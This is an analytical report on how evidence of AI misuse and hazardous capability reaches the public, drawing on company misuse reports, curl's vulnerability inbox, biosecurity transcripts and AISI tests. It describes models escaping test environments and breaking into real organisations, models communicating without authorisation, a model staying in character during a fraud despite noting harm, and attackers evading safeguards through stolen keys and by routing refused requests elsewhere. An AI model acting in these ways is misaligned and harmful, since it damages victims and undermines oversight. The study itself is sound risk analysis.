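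OpenAI suspended the accounts but didn't notify the authorities. It told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons, that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, and that it can detect and disrupt attempts to get dangerous biological information. It also said it informs law enforcement when it considers a threat credible, so it presumably didn't consider these credible. US law didn't require it to tell anyone (CybersecAsia, *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions*, 2026).

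According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk that summer because it could help people with little education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, but OpenAI lowered the risk rating in the autumn. Executives reportedly also told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals would hinder health researchers.

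The answers are still private, so outsiders can't check how good they were. Even an accurate answer is far from enough to make a weapon, and Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than chatbots. But for about a year, only the users, OpenAI's staff and the experts who reviewed the conversations knew that ChatGPT had given such answers, while everyone else saw a product that helped with homework and emails. The public would probably never have heard about the answers if some of those people hadn't talked to a reporter.

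The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents to the authorities within seven days. The government would then find out sooner, though the public might not.

### How attackers stay hidden

The people who asked ChatGPT about weapons used accounts that OpenAI could find and suspend. More careful users make that harder, and Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 describes several of their methods. The report, which also contains the ShinyHunters cases, covers hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (here, secretly copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, not typical ones.

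In most of the hacking cases, the attackers ran groups of AI agents that surveyed targets, broke in and copied data, sometimes for days at a time, rather than just asking a chatbot for advice. The attackers themselves mostly chose the targets and looked through the stolen material. One group left thirteen agents unsupervised, collecting documents from websites on a fixed schedule. An operation like that never produces a single shocking reply that somebody might screenshot and post online.

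One of the attackers, a French-speaking activist working alone with Claude, targeted European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in spring 2026. The activist got inside at least 14 of 42 organisations, then built a search engine for looking up people connected with a political movement by name, filled it with tens of millions of stolen records, and put it on the dark web.

The activist ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that connect a customer's software to Claude. Each key's owner paid for the requests made with it, and Anthropic's records attributed those requests to the owner. The activist also rotated between keys so that the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic.

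In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform disguised its users' locations and reached Claude through a service that keeps no record of conversations.

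When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model instead. Anthropic could therefore see what its own classifier had blocked, but could not directly see the other model's answers. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with the other AI companies and the authorities, but the operator was back within days.

Anthropic doesn't accuse the scientists of intending harm. The same research could lead to better vaccines, and the grant application described the scientists as civilians, although the work was planned for a military institute. Even someone who read the complete transcript might not have been able to tell what the work was for. In another case, a researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme told Claude to describe them vaguely in progress reports.

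Sometimes even the user doesn't know which model they're using. Anthropic says that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers. If this is true, some people who were impressed by Kimi that month had actually seen Claude's work. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, so its accusation warrants some caution. In the reverse case, a group of criminals sold cheap access to "Claude" that led to a different model.

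### What victims can see

Victims seem more likely than attackers to speak up, but they often don't know that AI was involved. A studio in China used Claude to run more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI characters talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio also hired people for video calls, so a suspicious customer could ask for a call and see a human face.

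Anthropic couldn't have spotted this fraud by reading any one conversation either. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and nothing in the messages showed that the customers believed they were talking to people. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning mentioned that somebody might be getting hurt, but its replies stayed in character.

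Hacking victims have a similar problem, because a strange login or a missing file looks much the same whether a person or an agent typed the commands. The attackers in Anthropic's report mostly used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and flaws that the victim had not fixed. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of a state or a large criminal group. Anthropic says they no longer can, because one person with AI agents can now run a campaign that would have needed a team a year earlier.

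Some organisations don't notice a break-in until an outsider tells them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs an alert service that notified 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The NCSC received only 1,831 reports of attacks in that year. Both figures cover attacks of every kind, with or without AI.

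### Break-ins that the companies missed

AI companies have the transcripts that victims lack, but someone still has to read the right ones. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how its models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests without anyone at the company noticing.

The tests were hacking puzzles like AISI's, each with a fictional target. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environments. The models at first treated the real systems they came across as part of the exercise.

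Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company's database containing several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library for programmers, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The library's security system removed the package after about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real.

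The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic started looking only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs and by the next day had identified all three incidents, which involved six runs in total. By the time it published its account, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

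The evidence had been in Anthropic's files for up to three months, and finding it took about a day once somebody searched. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring had neglected tests, especially those run by outside partners. It had watched some high-risk tests as they happened, but for most it only ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

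Random sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. Only six of the 141,006 runs were relevant, so a reviewer choosing transcripts at random would have to read about 15,400 for an even chance of finding one. The reviewer would also have to recognise it, even though break-ins are expected in transcripts of hacking tests. Even the full search missed the fourth incident, which Anthropic later found in transcripts the search had left out.

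In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, US Congress member Greg Casar (2026) argued that nothing in the company's explanations suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic began its review because a competitor had disclosed a similar failure, which supports Casar's point. The company calls the review proactive, which is fair in that none of the victims had complained.

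Casar notes that, according to OpenAI's own technical report, an internal team saw the company's models communicating without authorisation as early as late May, but nobody escalated it. The team had the evidence for weeks and didn't realise how much it mattered.

Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened in its tests. That seems plausible, since it had switched off the filters for these tests. Casar objects that nobody outside the company can check this while it withholds the logs. Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript of the run that produced the booby-trapped package. It said it was holding back the others to protect the victims.

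### How the public heard about the autumn attacks

In autumn 2026, much of the news about AI-assisted hacking came from government agencies that deal with the victims. On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors were reporting that attackers had used agent software designed to test a company's defences, most prominently a program called Artex.

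On 5 December, the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and law enforcement. Earlier that week, the US cyber security agency CISA had said that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI didn't name the targeted agencies or say who was responsible.

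According to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*, the New York Times reported that US officials increasingly suspected hackers linked to China of using Artex to get into an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database that police forces share, and systems at the Agriculture Department. The agencies haven't publicly confirmed this, and China denies it.

The public heard about these attacks two or three months after they began, compared with about a year for the ChatGPT conversations. One likely reason is that much of the evidence lay outside the AI companies. A break-in leaves traces on the victim's computers, and victims can report it to an agency that also receives reports from others. But unless the user acts on it, a conversation about poisons is recorded only at the AI company and in the user's account.

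Victims still need to know what to look for. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the FBI published 102 internet addresses and a set of technical traces that Artex leaves behind. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the NCSC advised organisations to keep detailed logs to help them recognise attacks by agents, and to plant decoys that no legitimate user would touch. An organisation without such logs might not be able to tell whether it belongs in the count. Increased attention to AI among victims and agencies could also explain some of the rise, but probably not all of it.

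The attacks are weaker evidence of an extraordinary ability than the headlines suggest. The NCSC noted that none of the weaknesses was new and that attackers could already get everything the agents' tools gave them. AI changed the speed, cost and persistence of the attacks. These changes matter a great deal to a hospital with an old password on an exposed server, but they are different from the ability to write exploits that Anthropic measured in Mythos Preview.

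The NCSC says many of the attackers also used cheap open models. When someone runs an open model on their own computer, no AI company has a log of the conversation, so no company can ban the user or write a report about it. As open models improve, company reports will cover a shrinking share of what attackers do with AI.

### What can a company's chosen cases prove?

A single well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen. If Anthropic's account is accurate, one activist with AI agents got inside 14 organisations. But the company decides which cases to publish, and it could publish the same number whether misuse had doubled or halved that year. The number and variety of published cases are therefore very weak evidence of how common misuse is.

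OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) contains seven case studies: two about scams, four about covert influence operations, and one about accounts, probably Chinese, that sought information about Americans and drafted deceptive emails to them. None is about biological weapons, although the conversations that the Journal later described had taken place the previous summer. Anthropic's September report does describe hackers and virologists, but the difference could just as easily come from what each company investigated and chose to publish as from who uses Claude and ChatGPT.

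Both companies mostly describe operations they caught and stopped. They can't describe the ones they never noticed, and they have little reason to volunteer the ones they handled badly. Anthropic also points out that people who openly state a harmful purpose are often not very sophisticated. Skilled attackers are more likely to hide their intentions, so attackers who get caught are probably less careful than those who don't.

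AI companies often learn about an operation from outsiders. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp, according to its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). A group that tracks Russian mercenaries tipped off Anthropic about a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. Companies get fewer such tips about biological research, because a scientist's conversation with Claude doesn't produce spam or fake news that a stranger might notice.

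Companies also see little of what happens after a conversation ends. In OpenAI's February report, a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men appeared to be taking in thousands of dollars a day, but the main evidence was what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT, which OpenAI couldn't verify. In another case, ChatGPT refused to help somebody linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. If the user hadn't come back, OpenAI would have known only about the refusal.

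It is even harder to tell how much the AI contributed. Anthropic tries to assess uplift from the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but it has no comparable group of attackers who worked without AI. In the ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues propose, it can observe something close to the numerator (performance with AI) but has to guess the denominator (performance without it).

Anthropic also has a commercial and political interest in how readers interpret its cases. It concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users, which it was already building. The cases support this conclusion to some extent, but the company's interest in it is a reason to give more weight to the details that don't help its argument.

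Anthropic estimates that Claude gave a bird flu researcher mostly clerical help, because Anthropic's classifiers had confined the work to its weakest models. It admits that its biological classifier, designed to keep novices away from known weapons, largely failed to hinder two projects on toxins. It also found that most of the influence operations it studied reached few real people. One advertising agency, for example, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, but hardly anybody responded.

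Outsiders can confirm some cases. Microsoft had already described the method that Russian-linked spies used to steal data from hotel guests, and the FBI had issued a public warning about one of the scams in OpenAI's report. The biological cases are much harder to check, because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries to protect the scientists. Unless the users publish their own transcripts, as some scientists have done, readers have to rely on Anthropic's account of what Claude contributed.

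Companies could make their reports more informative by saying how much they searched and what else they found. Anthropic did this once in its September report. It examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial and found about 35 separate research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

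## What can user reports, and their absence, prove?

Users also publish conversations, and they select them at least as heavily as companies select their cases. People share screenshots of chatbots explaining how to spread a virus or failing at simple arithmetic, but hardly anybody posts the thousands of dull exchanges.

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, shows how much a report should change someone's mind about a claim:

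odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true / chance of this evidence if it is false)

Odds of 1 to 1 mean a 50% chance. The fraction is close to 1 for a refusal, so a refusal is weak evidence about ability.

Suppose a user posts a conversation in which a model gives a detailed method for making a toxin. The model may understand the chemistry, but a much weaker one could have written something that looked just as impressive, because the user probably can't tell a working method from confident nonsense. Even if the method is correct, the model may have repeated it from a textbook that the user could have found with a search engine.

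The answer could also be lucky. If a million people ask a question that a model gets right once in 100,000 tries, about ten will have a genuine record of a correct answer, and other people will hear about those ten conversations rather than the rest.

A user who publishes a new, working exploit proves far more about what a model can do than one who publishes a recipe, as long as somebody checks the exploit. A model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody has described, which is partly why Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on unknown flaws. Anyone can also run the program to see whether the flaw is real.

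### Real and invented flaws in curl

The curl project, which makes a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, has had to do a lot of this checking. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and leader, estimates that curl has about 30 billion installations. From 2019 the project paid people who reported real security flaws.

By 2025 many people were using chatbots to look for such flaws. In May, It's FOSS reported that Stenberg had announced curl would instantly ban anyone who submitted "AI slop". He added that the project had not yet seen a valid security report made with AI help.

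In *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025), Stenberg estimated that about 20% of the year's submissions were AI slop and that only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Three or four people examined each report, usually spending about half an hour apiece but sometimes up to three hours. Even at the low end, that comes to about 30 hours of work for every genuine vulnerability.

The false reports could be elaborate. In a later talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg analyzed one that named a function that didn't exist and described an invented debugging session and crash, including made-up contents of the processor's registers.

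People rarely go to the trouble of inventing details to fake a flaw, so a detailed report used to be decent evidence that the report was real. A language model can supply those details effortlessly, which pushes the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule towards 1 and makes them weaker evidence.

A crash that the maintainers can reproduce is much better evidence. Suppose 5% of reports are real, and the maintainers can reproduce a crash from all of those but from only one false report in 1,000. Reproducing the crash then raises the chance that a report is real from 5% to about 98%. The maintainers still have to check that the crash happens in curl. In one week, two reports came with demonstration code that didn't use curl at all, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 19 September 2025.

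That same week, the project also received several detailed and highly accurate reports, mostly from Joshua Rogers, a security researcher using an AI code analyser. *A new breed of analyzers* (Stenberg, 2025) dates the first accurate AI-assisted report to 11 August, when a Google team reported a flaw that curl later confirmed and published. Rogers then sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, which led to about 50 fixes.

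Stenberg wrote in his email of 17 October 2025 that the maintainers had worked through 809 issues from two AI tools and had confirmed and fixed about 15% of them. Many were ordinary bugs that an attacker couldn't have used.

Stenberg's statement in May was an accurate description of what people had sent him. But many of those people were typing speculative questions into a chatbot in the hope of a reward, whereas Rogers had a specialised tool and knew what a security flaw looked like. Someone who judged AI by curl's inbox that spring would have underestimated what it could do in better hands by the autumn. (The models were improving too, so the difference wasn't all due to the users.)

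Curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports in February 2026, and AI slop submissions soon all but stopped. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that nearly every submission now used AI and that the project was confirming 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities, a rate at least as high as before AI. When Stenberg polled other maintainers, those of more than two dozen projects said they saw the same trend. He called the poll unscientific, and maintainers who had noticed nothing would have had less reason to answer.

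Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that by October, all of the hundreds of reports from recent months had involved AI to some extent. In early 2025, signs of AI writing were a good reason to distrust a report, but they no longer help distinguish true reports from false ones once every report has them.

Current AI tools still produce exaggerated reports. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, November 2026) describes an automated email from an Anthropic scanning service that reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg and the other maintainers checked them and confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so the suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it was meant to remove.

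The email's headline overstated the number of vulnerabilities ninefold. Calling the scan 89% wrong would be just as misleading, because 41 of the 45 findings were real problems of some kind. The maintainers had also recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

Stenberg's best-known judgment of AI is also a user report. After the Mythos scan found only one real vulnerability in curl, he concluded in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the hype about the model was "primarily marketing".

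But he had never used the model himself. Someone else ran the scan and sent him the results, and earlier AI tools had already prompted between 200 and 300 fixes to the same code. He acknowledged that Mythos might do much better on other software. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that the next release, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, so other people must have found plenty that the scan missed. His verdict is good evidence about one scan of unusually well-tested code, but weak evidence about the model's ability to write exploits, where Anthropic had reported the biggest improvement.

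### What experts could tell from the biology transcripts

Checking is much harder in biology because nobody can responsibly test a recipe for a weapon. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) describes more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists shared with the newspaper.

In one conversation, ChatGPT explained how to use a weather balloon to spread biological material over an American city. In another, Google's Gemini ranked diseases by the damage they could do to the cattle or pork industry. When a scientist asked Google's Deep Research tool how to make a virus that had once caused a pandemic, it gave 8,000 words of instructions.

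The Times left out the most dangerous details, so readers couldn't judge the answers for themselves. It showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University found some of the strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, who once worked in a high-security laboratory, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists, who often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make the virus.

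Experts like these can check an answer against the scientific literature and their own experience, so they can show that a model gave largely accurate information on a subject it should have avoided. That is enough to prove that its safeguards failed. The companies disputed how useful the answers were, but not that their models had given them.

Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, describes posing as a crime writer and asking a chatbot how a virus might spread. Its answers on the structure and reproduction of the virus were broadly consistent with published work. That makes them credible, but the model may have only repeated text it was trained on. If an answer went beyond the literature, an expert would need an experiment to check it.

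An expert also can't tell from reading a whole procedure whether it would work. The scientist who received the 8,000 words found some errors but thought the text could still significantly help somebody with bad intentions. Whether an error ruins a procedure may depend on whether the person following it would notice, and a transcript can't show that.

In 2023 Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, followed ChatGPT's advice on which materials to buy for a deadly pathogen. He put the unassembled pieces in test tubes, which a colleague took to a meeting at the White House. This showed that someone could obtain the parts, but not that a beginner could assemble them, a task that Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared to putting a Swiss watch back together.

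The person asking also matters. Esvelt knows which questions to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so his conversations show what an expert can get out of a chatbot. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, had a more worrying experience while testing an unreleased model for an AI company. It answered questions he hadn't thought to ask, including how to exploit a security gap in a large public transport system, so it was clearly contributing something of its own. Relman's confidentiality agreement kept him from naming the model, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

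Experts can also disagree about the same answer. Anthropic's Claude gave Esvelt a recipe for a toxin that would sterilise rodents, and he thought a biologist could adapt it to people fairly easily. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, replied that plausible text is very different from what someone would need to act. To settle this, researchers would have to compare what people achieved with and without the model on a harmless task of similar difficulty, rather than reread the transcript.

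The conversations also provide almost no evidence of how often chatbots give such answers, because scientists who look for dangerous answers chose which ones to share. The Times doesn't report how many harmless or useless answers they got.

In one real case from the article, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor whom they accused of trying to extract the poison ricin from castor beans for a terrorist attack. He had asked ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search for advice. According to Alexe, investigators concluded that he had not isolated any ricin.

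Alexe cites a count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties, mostly because the plotters made very impure ricin. We would therefore expect ricin plotters to fail to make usable poison with or without a chatbot. The case shows that would-be attackers consult AI, but it is close to worthless as evidence of how much AI helps them.

### How long can something dangerous go unreported?

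Positive reports are hard to interpret, and their absence may not be reliable evidence that chatbots are safe, even though we might expect a billion users to notice if they were dangerous.

Software flaws give reason for caution because they can go unnoticed for decades in programs that people use constantly. One of the flaws fixed in curl in June 2026 had been there since March 2001. Carlini and colleagues describe a 16-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a program that nearly every major video service relies on. The flaw appears only when a single video frame is divided into 65,536 slices, and real videos use a handful per frame. People could watch videos for a lifetime without triggering it, and automated tests that fed the program millions of random files also missed it.

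Stenberg noticed that people report a bug when curl does something they didn't want, whereas AI tools tend to find bugs that no user has run into. Hazardous abilities are similar in that ordinary use doesn't trigger them.

An absence of reports may also mean that nobody was accepting them. Curl's official channel received no vulnerability reports in July 2026 because the exhausted maintainers had closed it for a month. One person emailed Stenberg privately, and he ignored the message. Curl still had vulnerabilities during that time, and a single release in October fixed 22 of them.

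That release also ended a longer period without a published high-severity vulnerability. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) noted in May that curl had not published one since October 2023, even though it was now getting more than one report a day. He was careful not to rule out another, and one of the 22 flaws fixed in October was of high severity.

### A worked example

This table uses invented numbers to illustrate one hazardous ability over a typical week. The last step combines recognising a success with telling the public about it.

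| Step | Share who get through | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Use the product | | 1,000,000,000 |
| Attempt the task | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| Have the means | 10% | 100 |
| Get past the safeguards | 5% | 5 |
| Succeed | 10% | 0.5 |
| Report it publicly | 10% | 0.05 |

So a product with a billion weekly users and a real hazardous ability would produce one true report every 20 weeks on average.

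If a model has the ability and reports of it arrive independently at an average rate of 0.05 a week, the chance of a week without a report is e^(−0.05), or about 95%. If the model lacks the ability, the chance is 100%. After one week without a report, someone who thought the model was 50% likely to have the ability should therefore lower their estimate to about 49%.

A longer silence is stronger evidence that the ability is absent. If the ability is present, the chance of a whole year without a true report is e^(−2.6), or about 7%, so a silent year would lower the estimate from 50% to about 7%. This is strong evidence of safety only if the numbers in the table are accurate, and nobody knows the real reporting rate to within a factor of ten. If only 1% of successful users reported what they had done, a silent year would have a 77% chance even with the ability present, and the estimate would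 fall only to about 44%.

The public also never experiences a clean silence, because there are always false alarms. Suppose people publish 20 false reports a week as well. The share of true reports is then:

0.05 / (0.05 + 20) ≈ 0.25%

One report in 400 would be true. Over a year, there would be about 1,040 false reports and two or three true ones. Someone who dismissed every report unread would be right more than 99% of the time but would miss every real case.

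Even after careful checking, most accepted reports may be false when true ones are this rare. Suppose an expert recognises every true report and mistakenly accepts only 1% of the false ones. The expert's approval multiplies the odds that a report is true by 100, from about 1:400 to about 1:4, so only about one approved report in five would be true. The curl maintainers had an easier job in the first half of 2025, when about one report in 20 was real.

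Multiplying the percentages in the table is correct only if each one is measured among the people who passed the previous step. If each were measured among everyone who attempts the task, multiplying them would assume that having good tools is unrelated to getting past the safeguards. In practice, a skilled attacker is likely to manage both.

In the extreme case, the 5% who get past the safeguards all have the means and all succeed. Then 50 people succeed every week instead of one every two weeks. These people also have good reasons to keep quiet. If only one in 1,000 of them said anything, the public would still hear one true report every 20 weeks, despite 100 times as many successes.

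### What no events in many trials can rule out

If something has not happened in n independent trials, then with 95% confidence its true rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The rule estimates how common an event could be and still not show up. If the event occurs at rate p, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so any rate above 3/n would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time.

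The upper limit on the rate of misuse depends heavily on whether each exchange or each person counts as a trial. If none of the 133 million contractor exchanges without biological filters had been a serious attempt at misuse, the rule of three would put the rate below about one in 44 million exchanges. But exchanges by the same person aren't independent. Counting the roughly 50,000 people instead gives an upper limit of 6 in 100,000 people.

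Either way, the rule puts an upper limit on how often people misuse the model. It can put one on what the model can do only if the trials are attempts at the hazardous task. A billion requests for recipes and cover letters include no attempts to write an exploit, so n is zero and the rule gives no limit.

A few failed attempts are also weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. If a model fails a task ten times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. (This is the exact figure; the rule of three gives 30% because it is less accurate for small n.) That limit applies only to the prompts and tools used in those attempts.

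A success rate far below 26% may be enough for an attacker. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − 0.999^n, which is about 1% for ten attempts and 63% for 1,000. A user who tries ten times will almost certainly see only failures and may sincerely report that the model can't do the task, while a team that runs a campaign as large as the OpenBSD search will probably see at least one success.

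A hundred curious users making ten attempts each would also have a 63% chance of at least one success between them. But almost all of them would report failure, and any user who succeeded might not recognise the result. The team running the campaign can check all 1,000 results automatically and keep any that work.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Developers have the same problem before they release a model. They may test it on a few thousand questions, while users will soon send it billions, so a behaviour that never appeared in testing could appear every day.

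*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict rare behaviour from a small test. For each question, the method estimates the "elicitation probability", the chance that a single answer shows the behaviour. Testers can often do this without waiting for the behaviour to happen, because a language model assigns a probability to every piece of text it might produce. They can calculate that a particular answer has a one-in-a-million chance even if the model never gives that answer during testing.

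Most questions have negligible elicitation probabilities, so the danger comes from the few with the highest. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability in a set of questions rises predictably as the set grows: −log(−log p) increases roughly linearly with log n, where p is the highest probability and n is the number of questions. Testers can fit this line to the highest values in a small sample and extend it to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set.

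In an invented example, the most dangerous of 100 questions has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The tenfold increase in questions halves the exponent, from 10^(−6) to 10^(−3). If this trend continues, the most dangerous of 10,000 questions would produce the behaviour about 3% of the time (10^(−1.5)), and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 18% of the time. A tester who asked the first 1,000 questions once each would probably have seen nothing wrong.

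The forecasts worked for several kinds of behaviour, including helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and acting to gain power. They held for up to 1,000 times as many questions as the researchers had tested. Forecasting is much more informative than counting incidents, because a developer can see a risk growing while the count is still zero.

The method assumes that future questions will resemble those in the test. An attacker who keeps rewording a request until it works is not drawing questions at random, and could succeed much more often than the method forecasts. The method also predicts only how often a model will give a certain kind of answer, not whether the answer would work in a laboratory. And if the test contains only chat questions, extrapolating from it won't show what the same model could do with a code editor and a thousand attempts.

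## Do purpose-built tests show that the danger is real?

Testers design dangerous-capability tests to detect abilities that ordinary use hides. They ask the model to do the hazardous task, or a safe substitute, on every run. They supply the tools, remove as many refusals as they can, repeat the attempt, and score the result against a known answer or the results of human experts.

This makes a test far more informative than ordinary use. In the invented example with a billion weekly users, people who had the means and got past the safeguards succeeded one time in ten, and the public heard one true report every 20 weeks. Fifty test runs on the same model would produce about five successes, with a 0.5% chance of none. A tester who thought it 50% likely that the model had the ability could lower that estimate to about 0.5% after 50 failures. The calculation assumes that the testers gave the model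 a fair chance to succeed, which is hard to establish.

The idea of testing for danger in this way is only a few years old. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers should test both what a model could do in the wrong hands and how inclined it is to cause harm, and use the results to decide whether to train or release it. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a set of such tests on the company's Gemini 1.0 models. They found early signs of some dangerous capabilities, but no strong ones.

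Governments now run these tests too. The UK's AI Security Institute gets many models before release, and its researchers remove many of the restrictions that public versions have, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI*. The Institute passes its findings to the developers but doesn't approve or ban models.

### How models compare with experts

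On 18 December 2025, AISI published its first overview of two years of testing on more than 30 systems. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the overview is meant to cut through hype and misinformation.

AISI measured models' scientific knowledge with two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. The questions were hard even for people with doctorates or equivalent experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. AISI reports the models' scores relative to these experts' scores, so "60% better" in biology means a score of about 61% (1.6 times 38%).

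| Test | Human yardstick | Best models by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | Experts scored 38% | About 60% better, or roughly 61% |
| Troubleshooting laboratory work | Experts scored 44% | Almost 90% better, or roughly 83% |
| Troubleshooting from photographs | Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Overtook the experts in mid-2025 |
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks | Less than a year's experience | 50% success, up from under 9% in late 2023 |
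| Expert-level hacking tasks | More than ten years' experience | First successes in 2025 |

AISI's comparisons with human experts are more reliable in biology than in hacking. In biology, AISI measured how experts scored, while in hacking it estimated how much experience a person would need for each task. Other language models also graded many of the written answers, and AISI is still working on how to check that they grade well.

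Answering questions is some way from doing anything dangerous, so AISI also had models write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. It scored each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 meant that something essential was missing. Models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI confirmed that a few were feasible by having people carry them out in a laboratory.

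AISI also compared how well two groups of people without scientific training could write a protocol for recovering a virus, which means producing live virus from its genetic material. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group with AI as in the group with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rates differed by a smaller factor. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the AI group's rate would be about 54%, or 2.7 times as high.

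The models still had obvious weaknesses. They could find the right DNA sequences in online databases, even when AISI didn't tell them which sequences to look for, but they struggled to design a complete plasmid (a ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells) and would, for example, join the pieces in the wrong order. In a simulated computer network, they completed the easiest of the first three stages of an attack increasingly often, but rarely completed the other two.

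The hacking results are already out of date. AISI later found that Anthropic's Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity*. Mythos was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step break-in. But it stalled on a simulated industrial control network, and the Alliance thinks it is weakest on old or custom-built systems that were rare in its training data.

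These results are strong, and they come from a government body that doesn't sell models. They establish that models have a good deal of hazardous knowledge and, in hacking, practical skill, but not how much more harm a person could do with a model than without one.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, and their result is the best evidence sceptics have. In the summer of 2025, they brought 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

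The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so filters can't explain the result. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

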